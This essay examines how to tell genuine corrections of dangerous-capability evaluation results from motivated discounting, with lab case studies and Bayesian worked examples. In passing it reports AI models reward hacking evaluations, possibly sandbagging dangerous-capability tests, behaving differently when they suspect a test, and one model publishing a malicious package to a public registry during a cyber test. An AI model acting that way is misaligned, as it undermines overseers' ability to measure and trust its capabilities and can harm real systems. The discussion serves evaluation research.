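# Telling legitimate correction of AI evaluation results from motivated discounting

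## What does it mean to correct a dangerous capability result?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and many have promised to add safeguards or hold the model back if the results are bad enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Nine of the twelve policies contained thresholds, which are levels of capability, or test scores used to indicate them, at which the developer has said it will act.

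Sometimes a developer gets an alarming result, one that suggests a model has a dangerous capability, and then concludes that the test was faulty. That may well be right, since tests of AI models often break. But the developer also has reasons to want the result to be wrong, and outsiders usually see only the finished explanation.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Opus 4 could help people acquire a biological weapon. The threat scenario was that someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree uses a chatbot to make or obtain a weapon they couldn't otherwise get. Anthropic's policy at the time, which METR quotes, set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" such people.

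Nobody can test this by letting volunteers build a weapon, so the testers used a substitute task, described in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

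The grades determine the uplift, which is the assisted group's performance divided by the control group's. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports a control baseline of 25% and a threshold for "significant additional risk" of five times that baseline. This trial was one of ten biological tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 4. In its *System card* (2025), which reports the model's test results and safety conclusions at release, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the dangerous level of help. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

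The last step is still a judgement. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), Anthropic judged that the model could help a person with basic training synthesise a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that this conclusion depends mostly on how the model failed in sessions with human testers, where it showed poor strategic judgement and gave badly calibrated advice. Many human steps separate the scenario from the decision, and people can make a mistake at any of them, or allege one because it is convenient.

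### Where errors enter

The simplest error is a wrong answer key. Suppose a virology test has 100 questions, the threshold is 70, and the key is wrong on ten questions. A model that answers 74 questions correctly, including those ten, scores 64, which is a false reassurance. A weaker model that makes the same ten mistakes as the key can score 74 with only 64 correct answers, which is a false alarm.

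Other tests have the model work inside a simulated computer system, and the system can break. When engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of command-line tasks, they found that as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Their set-up ran each task in a sealed-off space called a container and shut the container down the moment it exceeded its allotted resources. In a hacking test, the same fault would make a model look less capable than it is.

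A broken environment can inflate a score too. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a trade-press commentary, describes a 2026 test of an OpenAI model in which the instructions ruled out internet access but the environment allowed it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. In one, the model solved its puzzle by publishing a malicious package to a public software registry. That solution is poor evidence of the skill the puzzle's designers meant to test. But real machines downloaded and ran the package, so a fault in a test does not by itself make the result less alarming.

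Graders make mistakes as well, whether they are people with a rubric or other AI models. Anthropic has said that AI graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers, or prefer models from their own developer, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. On a test of weapons knowledge, a grader can overstate a model's capability by giving high scores to padded, useless answers, or understate it by missing the one dangerous line in a short answer.

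Some models get a high score without completing the assigned task, which researchers call reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays figures from the start-up Gray Swan, which found hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, across 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a model hacks that often, a high score may be weak evidence of the capability under test. The reverse problem is sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considers it possible in its 2026 risk report that models would sandbag dangerous capability tests, either on human instruction or of their own accord.

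The direction of such an effect can be hard to guess. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* is about how often models misbehave rather than what they can do, but it reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Most people would probably have guessed that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

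Finally, turning raw scores into a conclusion takes a statistical model. To return to the uplift ratio, suppose the assisted group averages 60% and the control group 25%, which gives an uplift of 2.4. In a control group of ten, one person who scores 75% instead of 25% raises the group's average to 30%, and the uplift falls to 2.0. If a few weak participants instead lower the average to 20%, the uplift rises to 3.0. An analyst who treats the ratio as exact could report danger or safety because of who happened to sign up.

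A false reassurance is usually harder to notice than a false alarm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but one that fails might have succeeded with a prompt the testers didn't find.

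Developers acknowledge much of this themselves. Anthropic wrote in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The post is about how models respond to risky requests rather than what they are capable of, but many of the methods are the same. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to the company, seemingly minor design choices can change results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and how testers arrange the answer options. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting the configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

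Choosing multiple-choice over open-ended questions isn't exactly a mistake, since a developer could defend either format in good faith. It could also defend in good faith a switch made after an alarming score, and that switch might move the score to the other side of the threshold.

### Correction and motivated discounting

A correction changes a result, or its interpretation, because the measurement was wrong, whichever way the result moves. Motivated discounting happens when people give a result less weight than the evidence warrants because its consequences are unwelcome, whether or not they do so consciously. For example, an engineer might spend a week looking for bugs after an alarming score, and find only real ones, but would not have looked if the score had been low.

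Saying "the test was flawed" does not separate legitimate correction from motivated discounting, because it is true of nearly every test, and anyone who looks for a flaw will find one. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how difficult it is to build robust evaluations. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions on which evaluations rest, including that the substitute task is valid and that the testers have thought of all the important threats and drawn out the model's full ability. It argues that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well.

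A real flaw may also be too small to matter. If a model scored 85 on the earlier virology test, which had ten bad questions and a threshold of 70, it would still have at least 75 after losing every point it got on those ten. A developer that throws out this result is right that the answer key has errors but discounts the result too much. How much a given flaw should lower one's belief is a question for probability theory.

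### Three objections that people run together

"The test was flawed" can mean at least three things: that the measurement was wrong and the model's true score is different, that the measurement was right but has little bearing on real harm, or that the threshold was badly chosen.

The objection about real harm is often reasonable. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, stresses that a result can be valid without supporting the broader claim people base on it. In her example, a model can spot errors that testers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but this is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. Ho and Berg raise a similar worry about the Opus 4 trial, because a written plan does not capture hands-on laboratory skill or the difficulty of getting equipment. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the safeguards,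 because the tests left the risk plausible.

Thresholds can be faulty too. Ho and Berg were puzzled by the one in the Opus 4 trial, which was five times a baseline of 25%, or 125%. If the grades stopped at 100%, no result could have crossed it, and Anthropic had not published the range. More recently, the company reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi saw it as a narrowing, and found the new scenario reasonable as the main one but worrying as the only one. thezvi also expects developers to modify a threshold if a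 model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

A good threshold may also be deliberately low. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends a safety buffer, partly in case the lab has not drawn out everything the model can do and partly to give months of warning. A model can therefore cross the threshold before it is dangerous. Pointing this out afterwards does not discredit the test, because the threshold was meant to give early warning.

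Different evidence settles each claim. Checking an answer key can show that it is wrong, but showing that a written test has little bearing on real harm requires other experiments, perhaps in a laboratory. Where the threshold belongs is a policy question that the developer could have debated before any model took the test. Only the claim that the measurement was wrong can support a correction. The other two claims may be sound, but a developer that relies on them should say so, and should not describe changing its mind about the threshold as fixing a test.

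### Who tests, who pays and who writes the report

Business Standard notes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. Those companies also face the consequences of an alarming result. OpenAI commits, in the framework METR quotes, not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Milder responses also have drawbacks. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless uses.

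The same company then writes the account that everyone else reads. Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to under-report or under-test biological risks, and that readers can do little but trust the reported results. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the outside evaluator Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning". He has an interest in the matter because his firm conducts third-party tests, but motivated reasoning doesn't require bad faith.

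Outside evaluators only partly solve the problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, and potential conflicts of interest. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses this and states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers' conclusions did not change.

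None of this shows that any particular developer has explained away a result. With Opus 4, Anthropic had inconclusive evidence and a commercial reason to interpret it favorably, but it added the safeguards. Incentives are a reason to check corrections, and people must be able to do so without knowing anyone's motives.

### Five marks of an honest correction

Five features each make a correction more likely to be legitimate, and outsiders can see all of them at least partly. First, the search that found the flaw would have happened whatever the score. Second, the developer applied the same fix to reassuring results, including those of earlier models. Third, the developer reran the model on the corrected test, so there is a new result and not just an argument about the old one. Fourth, the developer had already written down how it would score the test and what would count as crossing the threshold,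 and it settled the correction before deciding whether to deploy. Fifth, someone with no stake in the outcome has examined the correction and agrees that the flaw is real and the fix is sound.

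## How much should a flaw in the test change what we believe?

Suppose a developer gets an alarming result and then finds a real fault in the test. It should now be less sure that the model is dangerous, but how much less? Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change the probability of a claim, gives a way to work this out. In its simplest form it is a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

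The prior odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before we see the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after we see it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

### An alarm from a sound test

Suppose an analyst thinks, before any test, that there is a 0.2 probability that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it has the capability in question. A sound test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. If the test flags the model, she multiplies her prior odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, by 9 to get posterior odds of 2.25. She then divides the odds by one plus the odds to get a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

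If the model passes instead, the likelihood ratio is 10/90, the odds fall to about 0.03, and so does the probability.

Even if the test has no flaws, a model that triggers the alarm has a 31% chance of being safe. Safe models are four times as common as dangerous ones in this example, so a 10% error rate among them produces a fair number of false alarms. A developer that says "we think this was a false alarm" could therefore be right about the model even when the test is sound.

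### A test that may not have worked

A void test is the other extreme, because its results are unrelated to what the model can do. Suppose it flags half of dangerous models and half of safe ones. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 50/50, or 1, so the analyst's probability of danger stays at 0.2 rather than falling to zero. A developer that shows its test was void has removed the evidence of danger without showing that the model is safe.

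Most flaws leave some doubt about whether the test worked. Perhaps the grading software was misconfigured on half of the company's machines, and nobody recorded which machine graded this run. The analyst gives a 50% chance that the test was sound, and would have given the same figure without seeing the score. The chance that a dangerous model triggers an alarm is then the average of 90% and 50%, which is 70%. For a safe model it is the average of 10% and 50%, which is 30%. The likelihood ratio is 70/30, or 2.33, and the posterior probability is 0.37.

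So even if there is a 50% chance that the test was void, the analyst should still think danger almost twice as probable as she did before the test. The same calculation for other degrees of doubt gives the following figures.

| Chance that the test was sound, judged without the result | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
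| 80% | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After an alarm, the analyst's estimate returns to its prior value of 0.2 only if she is certain that the test was void. Doubt about the test also weakens the evidence from a pass. The misconfigured machines that lower the probability after an alarm from 0.69 to 0.37 also raise the probability after a pass from 0.03 to 0.10. Whether 0.37 justifies new safeguards depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which Bayes' rule doesn't determine.

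The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2002) developed a general model of this situation in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, and their formula gives the same 0.37. In their model, a hypothesis makes an observable consequence more likely, and an instrument reports whether the consequence has occurred. A reliable instrument always reports correctly, while an unreliable one is a randomizer, equally likely to give a positive report whether or not the consequence has occurred. For an AI test, the hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, and the consequence is that it can do the substitute task. Even a reliable instrument can mislead about danger, because some dangerous models fail the substitute task and some safe ones can do it.

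The randomizer is a convenient assumption, and the philosopher François Claveau lists it among the limitations of the model in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Real faults often push results in a particular direction, as the container shutdowns on Terminal-Bench pushed scores down. Suppose a test with this fault flags only 10% of models, and the analyst again gives a 50% chance that the fault was present. After an alarm, her probability is 0.56, because a test broken in that way would probably have produced a pass. If the fault made alarms impossible, the alarm would prove that the fault had not occurred, and her probability would be back at 0.69. If the fault were instead something like leaked answers, and it made the test flag 90% of all models, her probability after an alarm would be only 0.31.

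A flawed test may also still partly work. Suppose the misconfigured grader flags 70% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, instead of flagging models at random. If there is a 50% chance of that fault, the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is 0.50 rather than 0.37. The statement that a test "may have been compromised" fits all of these cases, in which that probability ranges from 0.31 to 0.69. A developer that wants to discount an alarm therefore has to explain what the fault would have done to the score.

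Bovens and Hartmann also assume that learning whether the instrument is reliable is not, by itself, evidence about the hypothesis, though they note that this is plausible only in some circumstances. The assumption holds for a misconfigured grader but not for a hole in a sandbox that only a skilled model would find. Finding such a hole is a reason to worry, even if it is also cited as a reason to dismiss the alarm. If a dangerous model is twice as likely as a safe one to expose a fault, then finding the fault doubles the odds of danger and raises the analyst's probability from 0.37 to 0.54.

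### Surprise as evidence about the test

So far the analyst has learned about the flaw separately from the score, but she can also learn about the test from the score. Suppose nobody has found a flaw, and she gives the test an 80% chance of being sound because she knows tests of this kind often break. Imagine 1,000 models like this one, each with its own test.

| | Alarms | Passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
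| Dangerous model, sound test | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Safe model, sound test | 64 | 576 | 640 |
| Dangerous model, void test | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Safe model, void test | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| All | 308 | 692 | 1,000 |

Of the 308 alarms, 208 (68%) come from sound tests, as do 592 (86%) of the 692 passes. So before she has examined any code, an alarm should lower her confidence in the test from 0.80 to about 0.68, and a pass should raise it to about 0.86. Because she expects most models to be safe, she expects a sound test to raise an alarm on only 26% of models. A void test raises one half of the time, so an alarm is more typical of a void test.

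About one alarm in three comes from a void test, compared with one pass in seven, so it is rational to check an alarm somewhat more carefully than a pass. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998), a review of how people read research they like or dislike, likewise notes that not every bias breaks the rules of good reasoning. A physicist who hears that someone has built a perpetual motion machine is right to suspect the measurements first.

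But the argument has limits. The table has 100 void tests among the passes and 100 among the alarms, and in 20 of those void passes the model is dangerous. A developer with time to check everything has no reason to check only the alarms.

The argument also depends on the analyst's prior. If her prior for danger had been 0.5, a sound test would raise an alarm half the time, as a void one does, and an alarm would leave her confidence in the test at 0.80. If her prior had been 0.8, an alarm would have raised that confidence to 0.86. Arguing that a result is so surprising that something must be wrong with the test is reasonable for a weak model, but much less so when the previous model came close to the threshold and the new one is better at nearly everything.

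### Counting the same doubt twice

After an alarm, the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.53, since 164 of the 308 alarms in the table come from dangerous models. This figure already accounts for the analyst's suspicion of the test. She can also calculate it by averaging the probability of danger if the test was sound (0.69) and if it was void (0.20), weighted by the probabilities she assigns to those two cases after seeing the alarm (0.68 and 0.32).

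A safety team can easily make the deduction twice by accident. It might report 0.53, having already allowed for broken tests, and then someone argues that the result is so odd that they should trust the test less. The team lowers its trust in the test from 0.80 to 0.68, recalculates from the original prior of 0.2, and gets 0.46, although it has learned nothing new. Doing this again would give 0.38. Each round multiplies the odds that the test was sound by 0.52, so enough rounds would bring the estimate down to about 0.2 with no evidence beyond the first alarm.

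A less obvious form of the mistake comes from misunderstanding what someone means by "50%". Suppose an engineer, asked after an alarm whether the test worked, says there is a 50% chance that it did. If she is judging only from the machine records, the right probability of danger is 0.37, as before. But she may say 50% partly because the score shocked her. In that case she has already taken the surprise into account, and the analyst should average 0.69 and 0.20, which gives 0.45. Using her figure in the formula that produced 0.37 would count the surprise twice. To avoid this, the analyst needs to know what the engineer would have said had she not seen the score.

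That can be hard even for the engineer to know. The philosopher Mayo (1996) describes a closely related difficulty in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*. To apply Bayes' rule to a result they already have, people must imagine how strongly they would have expected it beforehand, which she calls "no mean feat".

Experiments suggest that people lean too heavily on their existing beliefs when they assess evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two purported studies of whether it deters crime, one that seemed to support their view and one that seemed to contradict it. People tended to accept the agreeable study at face value and criticise the other, and came away supporting their original position more strongly than the evidence warranted. Koehler (1993) notes that people often ignore, underweigh or reinterpret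 evidence against their beliefs even when they recall it easily.

The running example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose a model takes two independent, equally trustworthy tests, and one raises an alarm while the other gives a pass. If both tests are certainly sound, the likelihood ratios are 9 and 1/9, which cancel, so the analyst stays at 0.2. The results also cancel if she has the same 20% doubt about each test. But if she dismisses the alarm as the product of a void test and takes the pass at face value, she ends at 0.03, far more confident that the model is safe even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

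New evidence about the test can still justify a further reduction, but a second look at the same score isn't new evidence. Suppose the analyst, at 0.53 after the alarm, now learns about the misconfigured machines, and that this discovery would have lowered her probability that the test was sound from 80% to 50% if she hadn't known the score. She should go down to 0.37, the same figure she would have reached if she had learned about the machines before the alarm.

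A team can find real flaws in a test through a one-sided search. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, worked harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. An analyst can use Bayes' rule to decide how much a flaw should change her beliefs, but if the team looked for flaws only because of the alarm, she also has to account for why they looked.

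### An average that cannot move

There is a simple check on anyone who is interpreting test results, and it can be applied before the test runs. The probability that the model is dangerous is the probability that it is dangerous and triggers an alarm, plus the probability that it is dangerous and passes. Each of these can be written as a product, where the bar means "given":

P(danger) = P(danger | alarm) × P(alarm) + P(danger | pass) × P(pass)

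The left-hand side is the prior. The right-hand side is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result is. For a sound test, the sum is 0.692 × 0.26 + 0.027 × 0.74, which is 0.20. For the 80% test, it is 0.532 × 0.308 + 0.052 × 0.692, which is also 0.20. The analyst's confidence in the test follows the same rule. The average of 0.68 and 0.86, using the same weights as for the 80% test, is the 0.80 she began with.

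Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. LessWrong's reference entry of the same title gives its older names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. The rule implies that no honest plan for gathering evidence can, on average, move a belief in a chosen direction. A test will usually make a developer more confident that its model is safe, because most models in the example pass, but a few large losses of confidence must balance the many small gains.

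Yudkowsky's example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld described in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. It also treated both fear in prison and the absence of fear as showing guilt. Yudkowsky observes that someone following a single trial would hear only one half of each argument, and it might sound quite sensible. Spee could see both halves because he had heard many confessions.

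A developer is in the same position as the court if it would respond to every alarm by declaring the test void and going back to a 0.2 probability of danger. If 0.2 is the average of the two posteriors, and the posterior after an alarm is 0.2, the posterior after a pass must be 0.2 as well. So the developer must also treat a pass as uninformative, and cannot claim that it would have lowered the probability to 0.03.

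An outside reader may see only the developer's verdict that the test gave no credible sign of danger, and not the score itself. If the developer would have issued this verdict whatever the score, the verdict is equally probable for dangerous and safe models, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A reader who knows the developer would do this should keep their probability of danger at 0.2, but a reader who doesn't know may lower it to 0.03.

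A reader who can see the actual score and has her own reasons to trust the test can treat a pass as good evidence, even if the developer would have made excuses for a failure, because those excuses wouldn't have changed the score. Publishing raw results therefore matters more when readers doubt the developer's judgement.

Most developers will fall somewhere between perfect candour and explaining every alarm away. Suppose a developer explains away half the alarms from a sound test, without knowing which are false. It then gives a reassuring verdict after every pass and half of the alarms. The probability of danger after such a verdict is 0.13, about four times the 0.03 it would be if the developer explained away none. Its reassurance is therefore weaker even when the model really did pass.

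A developer that has dismissed every alarm so far may still be reasoning well, because every one of those tests may have been broken. Its reasoning should be judged by whether some alarm could have changed its mind. This is easiest to find out before the test, by asking the developer what it would conclude from each possible score. If it would still think the model was safe whatever the score, there is little point in running the test.

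### Blaming the model or blaming the test

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about a more general form of this choice. A prediction rarely follows from a theory alone. It also depends on auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the theory or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is false. In a passage Mayo quotes, the physicist Pierre Duhem wrote of the experiment that "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The philosopher W. V. Quine later argued that hypotheses are tested against the evidence "as a corporate body" (quoted in Gershman, 2019). This difficulty is called the Duhem-Quine problem.

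For an AI developer, the theory is that the model is safe, the auxiliary hypothesis is that the test is sound, and together they make an alarm improbable. If the test raises an alarm anyway, the developer can give up either one. Blaming the auxiliary hypothesis is sometimes legitimate. Gershman gives an example in which an assumption brought in to save a theory led to a discovery. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and they then found Neptune.

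The philosopher Jon Dorling proposed a Bayesian way of dividing the blame for a failed prediction in 1979, and developed it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). His main case is the motion of the moon, which appeared to speed up over the centuries. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this effect, and astronomers saw this as a triumph for the theory. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the same observations now contradicted the theory. Yet astronomers hardly doubted Newton, and instead gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter.

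Dorling asked whether this was just dogmatism. He supposed that a typical astronomer gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis a probability of 0.6. If the auxiliary hypothesis was false, the observation was about equally probable whether or not Newton was right. If it was true, Newton's theory excluded the observation, and Dorling estimated that only about one in fifty of the rival theories, weighted by plausibility, would have produced such an effect. Leaving out a factor common to all the cases, the calculation is:

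- Newton right, other influences matter: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- Newton wrong, other influences matter: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04
- Newton wrong, other influences negligible: 0.1 × 0.6 × 1/50 = 0.0012
- Newton right, other influences negligible: 0

These add up to 0.4012. Newton's theory accounts for 0.36 of that, so its probability is 0.897, almost unchanged. The auxiliary hypothesis accounts for 0.0012, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.003. On these numbers, the astronomers were right to blame the auxiliary hypothesis.

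The auxiliary hypothesis took the blame mainly because of the one-in-fifty figure, not because it was less probable to begin with. Hardly any serious rival to Newton could explain the moon's motion either, so the observation gave astronomers little reason to prefer a rival. Dorling shows this by swapping the starting probabilities. With Newton at 0.6 and the auxiliary hypothesis at 0.9, Newton falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary hypothesis drops to 0.067. Dorling contrasts Newton's case with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline. Other economic theories readily predicted the improvement that took place, so it counted heavily against Marx's theory.

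An alarm in a dangerous capability test is much closer to the Marx case, because the rival to "the model is safe" is "the model is dangerous", which predicts the alarm very well. Suppose we start with Dorling's probabilities, 0.9 that the model is safe and 0.6 that the test is sound, and keep the error rates from the running example. After an alarm, the probability that the model is safe falls to 0.76, and the probability that the test is sound falls to 0.35. The probability that the model is dangerous more than doubles, from 0.10 to 0.24, even for an analyst who began with a favourable view of the model and a poor one of the test. A developer cannot stay as confident as the astronomers did unless it can show that dangerous models would also rarely trigger the alarm.

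Michael Strevens offered a different Bayesian treatment in 2001. He wanted to isolate the effect that a failed prediction has purely because it shows that the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis cannot both be true. One can calculate this without estimating how well the rivals predict the evidence:

P(theory | not both) = (P(theory) − P(both)) / (1 − P(both))

Dorling starts with a probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary hypothesis. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.54. Learning only that they are not both true lowers the probability of Newton's theory to 0.78 and that of the auxiliary hypothesis to 0.13. On this approach, if one hypothesis was more probable beforehand, its probability always falls by less. Dorling denies that this rule holds when the whole effect of the evidence is counted.

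Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification was much stronger than it seemed. The observation usually contains more information than the fact that one of the two hypotheses is false. His formula gives the full Bayesian answer only if the observation is as probable when the theory is right and the auxiliary hypothesis wrong as it is, on average, when the theory is wrong. In the moon example, the observation is more than twice as probable when the theory is right and the auxiliary wrong, which is why the two methods give 0.78 and 0.90. Strevens replied that his critics had mischaracterised the proposal, since he had set out to isolate one part of the evidence's effect. A later comparison, *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, favours Dorling.

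The dispute matters less for the AI example than for the moon example. If the analyst starts with 0.8 for safety and 0.8 for soundness, and treats the alarm as proof that the two cannot both be true, Strevens' formula gives a 0.56 probability of danger. The full calculation, which allows for false alarms from sound tests, gave 0.53. For a developer that knows its test's error rates, the full calculation is better because it uses them. Strevens' formula is more attractive when nobody knows how a dangerous model would have performed on the test.

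### Where the numbers come from

Mayo's objection to Dorling applies to both treatments and to the analyst's calculation. Swapping the probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis throughout Dorling's example, including the judgements about the evidence, moves the blame to Newton's theory. The arithmetic can't show which set of probabilities was justified. Mayo concludes that Dorling has redescribed Duhem's problem instead of solving it. Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods as a way of improving scientific reasoning, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

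The objection is serious for dangerous capability tests, because a developer that wants a particular answer can choose its inputs to produce it. Suppose the developer says the prior probability of danger was 0.05, since earlier models were harmless, and the test had a 30% chance of being sound, since such tests often break. An alarm would raise its estimate to 0.08. A critic might say the prior was 0.4, since models are improving quickly, and the test was 90% likely to be sound, since its designers had used it before without trouble. The same alarm would raise the critic's estimate to 0.80. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and neither set of inputs is absurd.

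Dorling was aware of this danger in his own work. He insisted that the choice of inputs must not depend on whether they support the conclusion, and that the result should survive reasonable changes to them. A developer can follow this advice by publishing a range of answers. In the running example, if the prior stays at 0.2 and the chance that the test was sound ranges from 20% to 80%, the answer lies between 0.26 and 0.53. That whole range is above the prior, so the alarm should raise the analyst's concern, although how much is open to argument.

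Mayo would prefer to settle the question by testing the instrument. In her account, called error statistics, a claim is supported when it passes a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. She distinguishes lacking good grounds to rule out a fault from having positive grounds to think a fault caused the result. In her view, the moon's motion alone justified only the first, but Dorling's figure of 0.003 describes the second. Developers can blur the same distinction. Being unable to rule out a grading error may be a good reason not to conclude firmly that a model is dangerous. But a developer that says a grading error caused the alarming result should have found the error and shown that it could have had that effect.

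A Bayesian has little reason to reject this as practical advice. If two people disagree because one thinks a test was 30% likely to be sound and the other 90%, they should examine the test, and what they find will count as evidence on either theory. Doing the calculation first is still useful, because it shows which disagreement matters more. In the example above, if the developer accepted the critic's 90% but kept its own prior of 0.05, its answer would rise from 0.08 to 0.24. If it instead accepted the critic's prior of 0.4 but kept its own 30%, its answer would rise to 0.52. They might therefore do better to argue about why the developer expected the model to be safe.

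Developers also can't choose the inputs entirely freely, because they must use the same ones when the next result is good. The developer that gave its test a 30% chance of being sound can discount an alarm almost completely, but on the same figures a pass would only have lowered its estimate from 0.05 to 0.03. If the developer presented a pass on that test as strong evidence of safety in its last system card, it now has to explain what has changed.

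## Was the flaw found without regard to the result?

The main objection to asking how a flaw came to light is that a wrong answer key is wrong no matter who noticed it or why. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues carefully for this objection in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008).

Kelly imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*, who is sure that people do not have immortal souls and then hears Socrates argue that they do. The first Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, and he does not look for it. The same conviction makes the second Cebes go through the argument much more carefully than he otherwise would, and he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses, which he would have missed with any less effort. Kelly thinks the second Cebes has a good reason to reject the argument, just as good as if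 a believer in immortal souls had pointed out the mistake.

Kelly says the same of people who want an argument to fail. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly looked for flaws in arguments that we lack knowledge or free will, because he wanted to be able to conclude that we have them. If he found a real flaw, it would count for as much as if a committed sceptic had found it and been very disappointed.

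The objection is correct as far as it goes. Suppose an engineer who wants to avoid delaying a launch searches a test for faults and discovers that the grading software gave full marks to blank answers. The error is real regardless of her motive, and a critic who replies only that she wanted to find a fault hasn't answered her.

Unlike the engineer, most people who have to judge a correction can't inspect the grading software. They have only the developer's statement that it found a flaw, and how much they can learn from it depends on how likely the developer was to make that statement even if the alarm was justified.

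### What an outsider can learn from the announcement

Out of 1,000 models, the analyst's test in the running example would raise 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so the probability that a model is dangerous after an alarm is again 180/260, or about 0.69.

Now suppose that after every alarm, the team that built the model searches the test for faults. In 90% of the false alarms, or 72 cases, it finds something to report. But almost every large test has some defect, and this team is looking hard, so it also finds something in 60% of the true alarms, or 108 cases. The team reports a flaw 180 times, and in 108 of those cases the model is dangerous. When the analyst hears such a report, she should lower her probability of danger only from 0.69 to 0.60.

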